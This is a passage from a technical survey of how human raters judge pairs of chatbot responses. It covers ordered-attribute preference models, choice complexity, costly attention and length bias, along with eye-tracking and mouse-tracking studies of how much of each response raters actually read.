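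This evidence is stronger against carelessness than against an ordered rule. Someone who puts price first would also call price very important, and a tight budget is a good reason to put it first. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to offer better compensation and see whether people accept it. Killi and colleagues cite earlier studies in which better compensation may have led more people to make trade-offs, but they did not themselves vary the range in a way that would test this.

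Preference datasets can have the same problem. Suppose a rater consistently accepts up to three extra small errors in exchange for a longer answer. If the longer response in every pair has at most one more error than the shorter one, the rater will always choose it and appear to follow a length-first rule.

### Recovering the order from choices

If people follow an ordered rule, an analyst can try to recover the order by finding the one that correctly predicts the most choices. Trying every order becomes impractical as the number of attributes grows, since ten attributes can be arranged in about 3.6 million ways. Marketing researchers including Yee, Dahan, Hauser and Orlin published an algorithm for this problem in 2007, as Dieckmann, Dippold and Dietrich (2009) explain in *Compensatory versus noncompensatory models for predicting consumer preferences*.

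Moussa and Liu (2019), in *Learning Optimal and Near-Optimal Lexicographic Preference Lists*, use a shortcut to find the best order of attributes. Suppose the first three attributes on the list are refusals, length and accuracy, in some order. The fourth attribute matters only for pairs that tie on all three, and those pairs are the same whatever the order. The computer therefore needs to find the best order only once for each set of attributes, and ten attributes form only 1,024 sets. Moussa and Liu tested their method on simulated choices, 15% of which they had reversed. It predicted new choices better than a simpler method that builds the list greedily, one attribute at a time.

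A weighted sum can sometimes make exactly the same choices as a lexicographic rule, so a good prediction score doesn't show that people used the rule. Kohli and Jedidi (2007), in *Representation and Inference of Lexicographic Preference Models and Their Variants*, worked out when this happens for attributes with a fixed set of levels. For example, suppose a response gets 4 points for not refusing, 2 for having no errors and 1 for having a list. Not refusing outweighs the other two together, and having no errors outweighs having a list, so the response with the higher total is always the one that a lexicographic rater with this order would choose.

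When the first attribute varies continuously, as a quality score does, a difference in another attribute will outweigh a small enough difference in the first, however large the first attribute's weight. A rule that weights attributes and a rule that decides on one attribute first therefore make different predictions, but mostly for pairs that are nearly tied on the first attribute.

Real choices are also noisy. Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022), in *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences*, allow for this with a method called LORI, which combines an ordered rule with the logit formula. The probability that response A is clearly better than response B on attribute $i$ is

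$$p_i(A,B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(r_i(A)-r_i(B)-\varepsilon_i)}},$$

where $r_i$ is a response's score on the attribute, $\varepsilon_i$ is the threshold and $\alpha_i$ measures consistency. With two attributes,

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = p_1(A,B) + \left[1-p_1(A,B)-p_1(B,A)\right]p_2(A,B).$$

The first term covers cases where the rater chooses A on the first attribute. The bracket is the probability that the first attribute shows no clear difference, in which case the rater can decide on the second. With a length threshold of 50 words and a consistency of 0.1 per word, a 40-word lead would count as clear 27% of the time and an 80-word lead 95% of the time. LORI estimates the scores and thresholds from the choices and doesn't need a list of attributes in advance.

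Hüyük and colleagues first tried LORI on simulated cancer treatments. The simulated experts wanted to keep patients' white blood cells above a safe level and to shrink the tumour only once they had done that. LORI predicted 92.4% of new preferences, against 89.1% for a method that learns a single score. The gain was modest even though the preferences really were ordered. LORI also did slightly better when the preferences came from a single score, so better prediction is weak evidence of an ordered rule.

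They then applied it to about 2.5 million comparisons implied by decisions about who received donated livers in the United States. With the single-score method, they estimated that 1.6 extra days of life from a transplant could make up for each day of greater need, however large the difference in need. With LORI, they found a similar trade-off only for small differences. If one patient would die more than about 65 days sooner than another if neither received a transplant, no benefit to the second patient could outweigh that.

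An ordered rule makes sense for liver allocation because the procedure has two stages. The system offers the liver to patients in order of how sick they are, and clinicians then decide whether to accept it, partly based on how much their patient would benefit. Raters of model responses might behave similarly if their instructions ranked safety above everything else, but the order would then come from the instructions rather than the raters.

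### Length first and refusal first

Researchers can test for a length-first rule by making the longer response less and less accurate. The table shows how often three hypothetical groups of raters choose the longer response when the shorter one has no errors. In the first group, everyone weighs length against accuracy, with a weight of 0.99 on the longer response and −0.5 on each error. In the second, everyone gives length the same weight but ignores accuracy. In the third, 46% always choose the longer response and the rest care only about accuracy, with a weight of −0.5 on each error.

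| Errors in the longer response | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone weighs both | 73% | 50% | 27% | 5% |
| Everyone ignores accuracy | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| 46% put length first | 73% | 60% | 52% | 47% |

All three groups choose the longer response 73% of the time when it has no errors, which is also the overall figure for long responses in MultiPref. This average therefore can't show that anyone uses an ordered rule, and even a higher one might only reflect a very large weight on length. Only the third group's figure stops falling at 46% as errors are added, because that share of raters choose the longer response however many errors it has. Researchers could find out whether those raters ignore accuracy or rank it second by giving them pairs of equal length. Raters who rank accuracy second would choose the accurate response, while raters who ignore it would choose at random.

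Individual raters' records would also help test this view. A typical MultiPref rater judged roughly 80 pairs in which one response was much longer and the rater did not call a tie. A rater with a 90% chance of choosing the longer response in each pair would choose it in all 80 only about once in 5,000 times. Choosing it every time would therefore suggest that the rater was following a rule, or had a preference for length so strong that nothing else in the dataset could outweigh it.

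The existing results rule out a strict length-first rule for most raters. If everyone in MultiPref had used one, long responses would have won nearly every time. When *JudgmentBench* made the weaker legal document the longer one, lawyers chose it 56% of the time, so at most 56% of those judgements could have followed the rule. The true share is probably lower, since some lawyers may have chosen the longer document for its content.

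A semiorder would better explain why very long responses in MultiPref won barely more often than moderately long ones. Some raters may respond to length only when the difference passes a threshold, and not care how much longer the response is beyond that. But raters who can't tell how much longer it is would produce the same pattern.

An ordered rule is more plausible for refusals. Goswami and colleagues point out that lexicographic preferences are hardest to defend when a tiny difference in the first attribute overrides a large difference in the second. The difference between an answer and an outright refusal is rarely tiny. A rater who wants help may reasonably discard the refusal before comparing anything else, but refusals still sometimes win in Chatbot Arena, so not every voter does this every time.

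Researchers can test whether raters reject refusals before considering anything else by pairing the same refusal with answers that contain increasingly serious errors. A rater who weighs refusal and accuracy together should eventually prefer the refusal, for instance when the other response recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine. A rater who rejects refusals first would choose the dangerous answer even after recognising the error. Researchers would have to check that raters recognised the error, because a rater who missed it would make the same choice.

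## The view that hard comparisons make raters simplify

A rater may weigh everything in two short answers but judge two long reports mainly by their length and layout. On this view, when a comparison is too hard to work through, raters ignore some attributes or judge by one of them first. Economists call the difficulty of a comparison its choice complexity. They have studied whether it makes choices more random and whether it changes which attributes people rely on. The difference matters because random choices don't favour longer responses.

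### Measuring how hard a comparison is

The simplest measures are the number of options and the number of attributes. DeShazo and Fermo (2002), in *Designing Choice Sets for Stated Preference Methods*, also measured how attribute levels are spread, according to Danthurebandara, Yu and Vandebroek in *Effect of choice complexity on design efficiency in conjoint choice experiments*. Suppose response $j$ has a score $x_{jk}$ on each of $K$ attributes, and its average score is $\bar{x}_j$. The spread of its scores is their standard deviation,

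$$s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(x_{jk}-\bar{x}_j)^2}.$$

A response that scores 3 for accuracy, 3 for clarity and 3 for completeness has a spread of 0. One that scores 5, 3 and 1 has a spread of 1.63, and is harder to judge because the rater has to weigh its strengths against its weaknesses. DeShazo and Fermo used the average spread of the options and how much the spread varied between options.

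Swait and Adamowicz (1999), in *Choice Environment, Market Complexity and Consumer Behavior*, wanted a single measure that would cover all of this. They chose entropy, which information theorists use to measure uncertainty:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{J} Q_j \ln Q_j ,$$

where $Q_j$ is the logit model's predicted probability that a person chooses option $j$. With two responses, entropy is 0 if one is certain to win, 0.20 if the odds are 95 to 5, and 0.69 if they are even. With four equally attractive responses it is 1.39. Entropy therefore rises when there are more options and when they are closer in value.

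For a pair of responses, however, entropy depends only on the gap in utility. Two nearly identical answers get the same entropy as two very different answers whose strengths balance, although the two comparisons are quite different tasks for the rater.

Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, separate these cases by measuring how close one option comes to dominating the other, which means being at least as good on every attribute. Their measure is

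$$r = \frac{|V_A - V_B|}{\sum_k |\beta_k(x_{Ak}-x_{Bk})|} .$$

The numerator is the overall gap in value, and the denominator is the sum of the absolute differences in value on each attribute. If response A is more accurate by an amount worth 1 and the two are otherwise the same, $r$ is 1. If A's advantage in accuracy is worth 3 and B's advantage in clarity is worth 2, the overall gap is still 1, but $r$ is 1/5.

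The ordinary logit formula says that A wins 73% of the time in both cases. In Shubatt and Yang's preferred model, the better option wins with probability

$$(1-\kappa) - (0.5-\kappa)(1-r)^{\gamma},$$

where $\kappa$ is the error rate when one option dominates and $\gamma$ sets the shape of the curve. With $\kappa$ = 0.05 and $\gamma$ = 1, for illustration, A wins 95% of the time when it dominates and 59% when the rater has to trade accuracy against clarity.

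Shubatt and Yang tested the idea on choices between goods with several attributes, between gambles, and between payments at different dates. People who faced the same problem twice were 15 percentage points more likely to change their choice when the trade-offs were the hardest in the data than when they were the easiest. Harder trade-offs also made people slower and less sure of their choices.

These measures suit tables better than prose. Suppose two medical answers are identical except that one gives the wrong dose. The correct answer dominates, so $r$ is 1 and the comparison should be as easy as possible, yet a rater who doesn't know the dose can only guess. Shubatt and Yang acknowledge that dominance is more obvious in some cases than in others. Neither $r$ nor entropy measures length, so an answer given in 5,000 words can count as no harder to judge than the same answer given in 50.

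### Complexity and consistency

To find out whether complexity makes choices noisier, economists let the scale in the logit model depend on it. For two responses,

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu(V_A-V_B)}}, \qquad \mu = \exp(\theta_1 H + \theta_2 H^2).$$

If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are both zero, the scale $\mu$ is always 1 and complexity makes no difference. The squared term allows consistency to fall and then recover as choices get harder, or to rise and then fall.

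Swait and Adamowicz fitted this model to ten datasets with between 567 and 13,955 choices each. Four recorded real decisions, such as yogurt purchases and how people in São Paulo travelled to work. The other six were choice experiments about things like orange juice and camp sites. Complexity had a statistically clear effect in eight of the ten. In four of those, choices were noisiest at intermediate levels of entropy, and in the other four, noise fell steadily as entropy rose. For one of the orange juice surveys, the estimates imply a scale of 0.47 at an entropy of 0.75 and 1.8 at an entropy of 1.25.

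People may try harder when a choice is difficult, as Swait and Adamowicz suggest, or there may be less to disagree about when the options are nearly equal. Swait and Adamowicz also concede that differences in taste could account for some of the apparent change in scale. A further problem with pairs of responses is that entropy depends only on the utility gap, so making the scale depend on entropy only changes the shape of the curve that turns the gap into a probability. It doesn't measure how hard the responses were to read or compare.

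*Essays on Choice Modeling* (Contu, 2013) reviews many studies that vary the number of options and attributes. DeShazo and Fermo used two to seven options in one survey and six to nine in another, with seven to nine attributes. Choices were most consistent with three options. More attributes made choices noisier, as did the way attribute levels were arranged. Caussade and colleagues (2005) varied five features of a survey and found that the number of attributes affected noise most, followed by the number of options.

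The number of choices mattered least in that study. Respondents seemed to improve until about the tenth choice and then tire. Other studies in Contu's review differ on whether learning outweighs fatigue, and most of the effects are small. But raters in MultiPref made far more choices than most survey respondents.

### Why noise alone doesn't favour longer responses

Suppose that an advantage in accuracy has a weight of 1 and an advantage in length has a weight of 0.5. If two responses differ only in accuracy, the more accurate one wins 73% of the time at a scale of 1 and 57% at a scale of 0.3. Changing the scale doesn't change the ratio of the weights, though. The table compares the effect of a change in scale with that of a rater who checks accuracy less when comparisons are hard but still notices length.

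| Comparison | Weight on accuracy | Weight on length | Long, inaccurate response beats short, accurate one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Hard, and choices only get noisier | 0.3 | 0.15 | 46% |
| Hard, and the rater checks accuracy less | 0.3 | 0.5 | 55% |

Noise raises the win rate of the long, inaccurate response from 38% to 46%, which an analyst who looked only at such pairs might mistake for a stronger preference for length. But noise can only pull the win rate toward 50%. To explain a length bias, complexity has to change the relative weights of the attributes, presumably in favour of those that are easy to compare.

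Noise can make length look more important than accuracy. Suppose accuracy has a true weight of 2 and length a true weight of 1. Most of the pairs that differ in accuracy are long technical answers, which raters judge more noisily, at a scale of 0.3. Most of the pairs that differ in length are short chats, which they judge at a scale of 1. An analyst who assumes the same scale for all pairs will estimate weights of about 0.6 for accuracy and 1 for length, reversing their true order.

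In a study of risk attitudes, Jagelka estimates that ignoring the mistakes people make through inattention on a more complex task biases the median person's measured risk aversion by 50%.

### Evidence that people change how they choose

In *Choice Task Complexity and Decision Strategy Selection*, Swait and Adamowicz (1997) looked for a change in relative weights in another survey about frozen orange juice. Its 280 respondents made 3,942 choices, up to 16 each, among products that differed in brand, grade, sweetness, package size and price.

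They used a latent class model whose classes are states that a person can enter or leave, rather than fixed groups of people. The probability of being in each state depends on the entropy of the current choice and on the total entropy of all the person's earlier choices. That total represents accumulated mental effort. Each state has its own attribute weights, so people can shift toward some attributes as well as become noisier.

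The best model had three states. In one, people used all five attributes. In another, they relied mainly on brand and sweetness, and in the third on a few details of particular brands. Swait and Adamowicz report that people most often began by using all the attributes, and that reliance on brand and sweetness became more likely as effort accumulated. (They note that the model estimates the share of people in each state and doesn't follow individuals from one to another.)

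The working paper's equations and coefficients, as printed, contradict this conclusion. For a choice with an entropy of 1.2, they imply that the chance of relying on brand and sweetness falls from 45% at the start of the survey to 31% about halfway through, while the text and graphs show it rising. The most likely explanation is a sign error in the equations, but the discrepancy still weakens the evidence.

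Even if the text is right, people who fell back on brand and sweetness seem to have been avoiding two things they disliked, generic brands and added sugar. They were not choosing the attributes that were easiest to see, because the survey listed the price as plainly as the brand. A tired rater might similarly fall back on rejecting refusals or rude answers, which would not favour longer responses.

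Eye-tracking gives more direct evidence that people look at a smaller share of the information when there is more of it. In *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity*, Grebitus and Roosen (2018) recorded eye movements in two choice experiments with 109 and 117 participants, and varied the numbers of attributes and options. Participants overlooked single attributes and sometimes whole options. Adding options significantly increased the share of attributes they overlooked, and accounting for the overlooked attributes changed the estimated weights more in the more complex experiments. Grebitus and Roosen conclude that two options are better than four.

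An older eye-tracking study, by Russo and Dosher in 1983, gives the view less support. They tracked people's eyes as they chose between two options, and asked them how they had decided. According to Swait and Adamowicz, some people ignored the less important attributes, and others just counted the attributes on which each option was better. Neither shortcut seemed to depend on how difficult the choice was. People may simplify routinely, in which case easier comparisons would not make them much more thorough.

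### Costly attention

The main theory of why people simplify is costly attention, which economists also call rational inattention. A person starts with some expectation about the options and can learn more, at a cost. In 2015 Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out what such a person will choose if the cost is proportional to the reduction in uncertainty, measured by entropy. The result is a logit formula with an extra term:

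$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{v_A - v_B}{\lambda} + \log\frac{p_A}{p_B}.$$

Here $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the true values of the responses, and $\lambda$ measures how much effort attention takes. The person chooses A in a share $p_A$ of the comparisons that look the same at first glance, and B in the rest, $p_B$.

Because $\lambda$ divides the difference in value, the scale falls when attention takes more effort. If nothing visible distinguishes the responses beforehand, the two shares are equal and the extra term is zero, so complexity produces only noise. But a rater can see at once which response is longer. If longer responses are usually better, the extra term makes the rater more likely to choose them, and this term grows as attention takes more effort.

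Suppose the longer response is better in 60% of pairs and the shorter one in the other 40%. Choosing the better response is always worth 1 to the rater, who has no preference about length itself. Solving the formula for different costs gives the following results.

| Cost of attention, λ | Chooses the longer response when it is better | Chooses the longer response when it is worse | Chooses the longer response overall |
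|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 93% | 19% | 63% |
| 1 | 87% | 48% | 72% |
| 2 | 94% | 86% | 91% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the penalty for attention is low, the rater usually finds the better response. At a penalty of 2, the rater looks only a little and picks the longer response 86% of the time even when it is worse, which noise alone could not produce. Above a penalty of about 2.5, looking isn't worthwhile, and the rater always picks the longer response.

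Only the size of $\lambda$ relative to the stakes matters, so halving what the rater gains from a correct choice has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$. Some evidence suggests that people respond sensibly to the effort that attention takes. Carvalho and Silverman randomly varied the complexity of financial choices and found that less skilled people were more likely to take a simple alternative when the choice was complex. Attention takes more effort for these people, which could justify much of the money they lost by taking the simple alternative.

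The theory may still overestimate raters, because it assumes they know how often longer responses are better. A rater who learned this from one set of models could keep relying on length after developers switched to models that pad their answers.

### Longer texts and longer chats

Most of the time spent rating a response goes into reading and checking it. At 250 words a minute, a rater can read two 200-word answers in under two minutes but needs almost ten for legal documents of 1,400 and 1,000 words. In both cases the rater can see at a glance which is longer. If raters simplify hard comparisons, length should therefore count for more, relative to accuracy, when both texts are long.

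Two experiments described earlier fit this prediction. Prolific raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* mostly rejected padded answers to single-sentence questions. Lawyers in *JudgmentBench*, who had much more to read, chose the longer document 56% of the time when it was the weaker one. But the experiments also differed in their raters, their subjects and what the extra words contained, so comparing them does not test the effect of reading effort.

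A regression could separate noise from a shift toward length. Let $a$ and $\ell$ be the differences in accuracy and length between two responses, and $T$ their total number of words. Then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = e^{\theta T}(\beta_a a + \beta_\ell \ell) + \gamma T \ell .$$

If long texts only make raters noisier, $\theta$ will be negative and $\gamma$ zero. If they also push raters toward the longer response, $\gamma$ will be positive. The analyst needs at least one attribute besides length, because with length alone a change in scale can't be distinguished from a change in weight.

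In an ordinary preference dataset, long responses tend to answer different prompts from short ones, and users may value detail more on the prompts that get long responses. An experimenter could avoid this problem by adding the same 500 words of correct background to both responses in a pair, which would leave their differences in accuracy and word count unchanged. If raters then chose the longer response over a more accurate one more than half the time, and had not done so before the addition, the extra reading would be the likely cause.

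In a chat with many turns, the rater also has to know what came before. The last answer may recommend a peanut sauce to a user who mentioned a peanut allergy six messages earlier. A rater who skims the conversation will miss the mistake but still see the answer's length and layout. Users of Chatbot Arena rate their own chats and already know what they asked for, so this problem should be smaller for them than for annotators who read a stranger's chat.

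### Several responses at once

Developers sometimes ask raters to rank several responses instead of choosing between two. For InstructGPT, OpenAI had raters rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of $J$ responses contains $J(J-1)/2$ pairwise comparisons, so four responses give six comparisons and nine give 36.

Ranking responses takes less reading than comparing them in pairs. A rater who ranks four 300-word responses has 1,200 words to read, whereas showing the same responses as six separate pairs would bring the total to 3,600. But the six comparisons in a ranking are not independent, because misreading one response can make all three comparisons that involve it wrong.

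Survey choices were most consistent when people had three options, but this finding may not apply to comparing model responses. In a survey table, people can compare prices by reading along a row. To compare four responses on accuracy, a rater has to find the relevant claims in each and remember them. Even in surveys, having more options doesn't make choosing harder for everyone. Contu describes a study by Burton and Rigby in which people chose how many options to see, and those who asked for four or six generally made more consistent choices.

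With more than two options, complexity can also cause biases that it doesn't cause in pairs. In Shubatt and Yang's model, a person choosing between two options may make mistakes but still picks the better one more often than the worse one. They may no longer do so when a third option is easier to compare with one of the two than with the other.

Suppose a short response is slightly better than a long one, but the two are so different that the rater can hardly tell which is better. A third response resembles the long one but has obvious errors. The rater can see that the long response is better than the third, which is some evidence that the long response is good. The rater has no such evidence for the short response, so the model predicts that the rater will favour the long one.

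A flawed copy of the short response would help the short response in the same way. Whether rankings favour length therefore depends partly on which other responses the rater sees. If most of them are long and alike, the best long response will be clearly better than several others, an advantage that a lone short response lacks. Researchers could test this by showing raters the same two responses alongside different sets of other responses.

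### Nearly equal responses

Developers often generate both responses in a pair with the same model, so the two can be very close in quality. Length will decide more of these comparisons even if raters don't simplify. With the weights of 1 and 0.5 used above, a longer response wins 62% of the time against an equally accurate one, but only 8% of the time against one that is better on accuracy by three units, even though the weight on length is the same in both cases. To show that raters simplify, a study would have to find that the longer response wins more than 62% of the time when equally accurate responses are harder to compare.

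Shubatt and Yang's measure offers a way to vary the difficulty of a comparison. In an easy pair, the responses could differ in only one sentence, so that the better response is at least as good on every attribute. A harder pair could have the same overall gap in quality, but with one response more accurate and the other clearer. If trade-offs only add noise, the weights on all the attributes should shrink together in the harder pairs. If raters rely on length when trade-offs are hard, the weight on length should shrink less than the others, or grow.

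Raters can also avoid a hard comparison by calling it a tie. Koemle and Yu (2020), in *Choice experiments in non-market value analysis*, cite some evidence that survey respondents who find a choice too complex are more likely to keep things as they are. If many ties in MultiPref came from raters who gave up, an analyst who excludes ties removes the hardest comparisons and will underestimate the effect of complexity. *Subjective choice difficulty in stated choice tasks* describes a survey that asked people to rate the difficulty of each choice. Asking raters the same question would help distinguish those who found two responses equally good from those who found them too hard to compare.

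## Whether raters read the responses in full

Each explanation so far depends partly on how much of a response raters read. Three recent studies recorded raters' reading with an eye tracker, a webcam or the mouse. Raters left some of the text unread, and in two of the studies they paid less attention to the later parts of a response. But when responses are short, raters seem to skip too little for skipping alone to reduce the weight they give accuracy to near zero.

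### How the studies recorded reading

*Tracing How Annotators Think* describes the largest of the three datasets, PreferRead. The researchers recruited 300 people on Prolific to judge ten response pairs each from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Three people judged each of the 1,000 pairs. The screen showed the prompt and both responses as blurred text, which became legible only where the rater placed the mouse. The software recorded how long the mouse stayed on each word. Responses averaged about 136 words, and the researchers left out the longest tenth of the items.

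In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 participants in a laboratory. All the participants had at least a master's degree. Each compared two responses to each of 30 prompts, and could decline prompts they knew too little about. The responses averaged only 58 words and appeared on the screen one at a time. They came from OASST1, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked.

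*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) came closest to studying ordinary chatbot use. Its dataset, IFLLM, covers 59 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. The workers chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked at least three questions on each. In 695 comparisons, they saw answers from two models side by side and said which they preferred. About ten times a second, the website recorded the mouse's position and used the webcam to estimate where the worker was looking.

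### How much of a response raters read

In PreferRead, a word counts as read if the mouse rested on it for at least 160 milliseconds. By that measure, raters read 55% of the words in the responses and 59% of those in the prompts. Participants in OASST-ETC did not look directly at 51% of the words.

These figures can understate how much of a response raters read, because readers normally skip short or predictable words such as "a" and "the" and can often recognise a word without looking straight at it. Suppose one rater dwells on 55 words spread evenly through a 100-word response, while another dwells on 70% of the first 79 words and then stops. Both dwell on about 55% of the words, but only the first could notice an error in the last sentence.

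Raters in PreferRead skipped few words near the beginning of a response and more as it went on, especially in the response they rejected. On average, they skipped 21.7 words in rejected responses and 15.6 in chosen ones. These counts must use a looser definition of reading than the 55% figure, which would leave about 61 words unread in a 136-word response. They may include only words that the mouse hardly touched. If so, raters skipped roughly 16% of a typical rejected response and 11% of a chosen one.

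Raters rarely made a judgement after reading almost nothing. The researchers discarded judgements in which the rater had uncovered less than 10% of the words, and these made up 1.9% of the total. Some may have been accidental clicks that raters couldn't go back and correct.

In IFLLM, workers also attended mainly to the early part of a response. They reached the end of short responses quickly and then went back over them, but they moved slowly through long ones and spent more of their time on the early part. Individual workers varied widely. Some read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then turned back, and some barely read the response at all.

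People who barely read are probably more common among paid raters than IFLLM suggests. Chang and colleagues flagged workers who seldom looked at the responses or viewed little of the text, then checked the summaries these workers had written of their conversations. They removed 24 of the 83 workers, so some of the least attentive are missing from the data.

PreferRead, by contrast, may overstate how much raters skip on a normal screen. Uncovering text with a mouse is slower than ordinary reading, and some participants in a pilot study complained about it. The theory of costly attention predicts that people will read less when reading takes more effort. The participants in OASST-ETC had good reasons to read carefully, since they were in a laboratory with short texts on subjects they felt able to judge. None of the studies tested anything like the 1,000-word legal documents in *JudgmentBench*.

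### Reading more of the preferred response

Raters in PreferRead re-read something in 54% of comparisons. They re-read the response they went on to choose in 38% of cases, the prompt in 26% and the rejected response in 25%. Among raters who re-read anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, possibly to check a decision they had more or less made.

This makes it hard to say whether reading affects the choice or the choice affects reading. One rater might see by the second sentence that a response has misunderstood the question, and stop reading. Another might happen to read one response more closely, find more useful points in it, and choose it for that reason. In both cases the recording would show more reading of the chosen response.

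The same uncertainty affects the main result from IFLLM. Chang and colleagues first tried to predict workers' choices from the text of the question and the two answers. Reward models trained on this text were right about 55% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, when asked to pick the better answer, was right 53% of the time. They then trained a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on features of the workers' reading. It was right 64% of the time, or about 60 more correct predictions out of 695 than the reward models made.

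The most useful features included how long workers spent on each response and how far they got through it. Chang and colleagues think people spend more time on a response they like and tend to finish it. If so, the recordings partly reflect a preference that has already formed, and the improvement from 55% to 64% is little evidence of what produced it.

The 64% may also be slightly too high. Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all 695 comparisons, including the ones they later tested the model on. When they used every feature, accuracy was 61%. Mouse data helped more than gaze data, partly because workers had to move the mouse to the text box to scroll through a long answer.

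Lopez-Cardona and colleagues report that participants spent more time per word reading rejected responses than chosen ones, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The "chosen" and "rejected" labels come from the original rankings by OASST1 volunteers. The study's participants agreed with those rankings only 58% of the time, so they preferred many of the "rejected" responses they read.

Some of the difference in reading time probably comes from the wording of the responses. The researchers used a model that predicts eye movements from text alone, without information about preferences. Across all the responses, the model also predicted more reading time per word for the rejected ones, though the gap was smaller.

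Chosen responses in OASST-ETC were also clearly longer. This result, too, describes the volunteers' rankings, since the 24 participants had no influence on which response counted as chosen. The researchers also picked the highest- and lowest-ranked suitable responses to each prompt, which may have made the difference in length larger than in ordinary pairs.

### Whether skipping text changes the choice

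In PreferRead, pairs of raters who agreed had read 58% of the words, and pairs who disagreed had read 57%. If raters skip text because they are careless, those who read less should disagree with each other more. If they skip it because the better response is already obvious, those who read less should disagree less. Skipping may have little effect on choices in these data, or the effects of carelessness and easy decisions may cancel out.

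Disagreement was more closely related to slow reading. Raters who disagreed spent 338 milliseconds per word, compared with 315 for those who agreed, and they were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses. This is weak evidence that people put more effort into close comparisons instead of simplifying when a choice is hard, because raters can also disagree when their tastes differ and each finds the choice easy. Raters were also no more likely to re-read when the two responses were similar in meaning.

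Agreement between raters is a poor test of whether skipping text makes ratings worse. Two raters can agree because both stopped before a wrong dose in the last paragraph, or because both judged by length. The researchers conclude that skimming does not necessarily make ratings worse, but they had no independent measure of which response was better. To find out what raters miss, someone would have to put errors at known places in the responses and compare raters who read that far with raters who did not.

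### Seeing length without reading

Gaze recordings are much better at showing attention to a phrase than attention to length. A rater who lingers on a number has probably noticed it, but a rater can notice a response's length without looking at any part of it for long.

The interface in PreferRead blurred the text, so raters could probably still see how much space each response took up, and perhaps where its paragraphs began. The researchers don't say whether raters could see these things or make out lists and bold text. A rater who uncovered only a third of the words could still have chosen the response that looked longer.

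The other two interfaces made length harder to compare. Participants in OASST-ETC saw one response at a time and had to remember how long the first one was. In IFLLM, long answers overflowed their text boxes, so workers had to scroll to see how long they were. Any preference for answers that look longer at a glance may therefore vary with the page design.

An experimenter could use the blurred interface to separate the effect of visible length from the effect of content. In randomly chosen comparisons, the second half of both responses would stay blurred even under the mouse, so raters could see how long each response was but couldn't read the end. The weight raters give to length should fall in these comparisons if they like longer responses for what the extra text contains, and stay about the same or rise if they take length as a sign of quality. Because the experimenter would decide how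 much raters could read, the result would not depend on whether raters read more of what they like.

### Looking at an attribute and using it

Economists using eye tracking have found that people who seem to ignore an attribute in a choice experiment have often looked at it. Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper (2018), in *Inferring Attribute Non-Attendance Using Eye Tracking in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, reanalysed two experiments in which European students chose among products with six attributes each. In one, 59 students made 12 choices among coffee makers, and in the other, 70 students made 20 choices among laptops.

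Every student looked at every attribute at some point. But a latent class model that also allowed tastes to vary estimated that most students used only three of the six attributes to choose a coffee maker and four to choose a laptop. Fewer than 1% used all six. A student who looked at the brand but didn't use it may not have cared about brands, or may have ignored it to make the choice easier. The gaze data can't distinguish between these reasons. Some students may also have looked at an attribute in the first few choices and paid it little attention afterwards.

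Yegoryan and colleagues then added gaze to the model. They let the probability $a_k$ that a student uses attribute $k$ depend on how much the student looked at it:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_k+\gamma v_k)}} .$$

Here $v_k$ is how many standard deviations the student's number of looks at the attribute was above or below their average for all six. The constant $c_k$ differs for each attribute, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly looking predicts use. In both experiments $\gamma$ was clearly positive, so students were more likely to use the attributes they looked at more.

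However, the link between looking at an attribute and using it varied by attribute. In the coffee maker experiment, the estimates imply that a student who looked at the brand an average amount had an 83% chance of using it. For the machine's design, which the survey showed as a picture, the chance was only 7%, rising to 56% for a student who looked one standard deviation more than average. Yegoryan and colleagues suggest that pictures take more looking to process. By the same reasoning, a fixed cut-off such as 160 milliseconds might be long enough for a familiar word but too short for a formula or a line of code.

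Adding gaze data to the model changed the most likely set of attributes for 47% of the coffee maker students and 67% of the laptop students. A set counts as different even if only one attribute changed, so many of these students may have been only partly misclassified. Predictions of choices that the researchers had held back hardly improved, going from 67% to 68% correct for coffee makers and staying at 70% for laptops. Choices alone thus seem to show reasonably well how a group behaves, but less reliably which attributes a particular person used. This would be expected if a dozen choices contain too little information to distinguish a small weight from zero.

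Other studies also find that people look at most of the information in a survey table. In *Visual attention and attribute attendance in multi-attribute choice experiments*, Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley report that only a minority of respondents systematically failed to look at some attributes. The attributes respondents said they had ignored differed substantially from those they had not looked at, though both measures helped to explain their choices. In *Using eye-tracking as an aid to design on-screen choice experiments*, Cubero Dudinskaya, Naspetti and Zanoli (2020) found that people looked at most attributes most of the time. They used eye tracking and people's own statements to decide which of seven attributes to drop from their survey.

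Conversely, people sometimes use an attribute they apparently never looked at. Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues (2017), in *Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments*, had 81 American coffee buyers choose between packages that differed in price and in four sustainability labels. They tried several definitions of visually ignoring an attribute and, for each definition, estimated a separate weight for the people who met it.

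Some of the labels that people visually ignored had no effect on their choices. Price always had an effect, even when "ignored" meant that the eye tracker recorded no look at it during that choice. The tracker didn't count looks shorter than 80 milliseconds, so it may have missed a quick glance, or people may have seen the price from the corner of the eye. The length of a response is even easier to notice in a glance or from the corner of the eye.

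Recordings of raters are just as hard to interpret. In PreferRead's beef patty example, the rater lingered on the remark about mayonnaise as a weapon, so they almost certainly noticed it. The recording can't show whether the rater found the remark funny, or thought it was a flaw and chose the response despite it.

### What partial reading can explain

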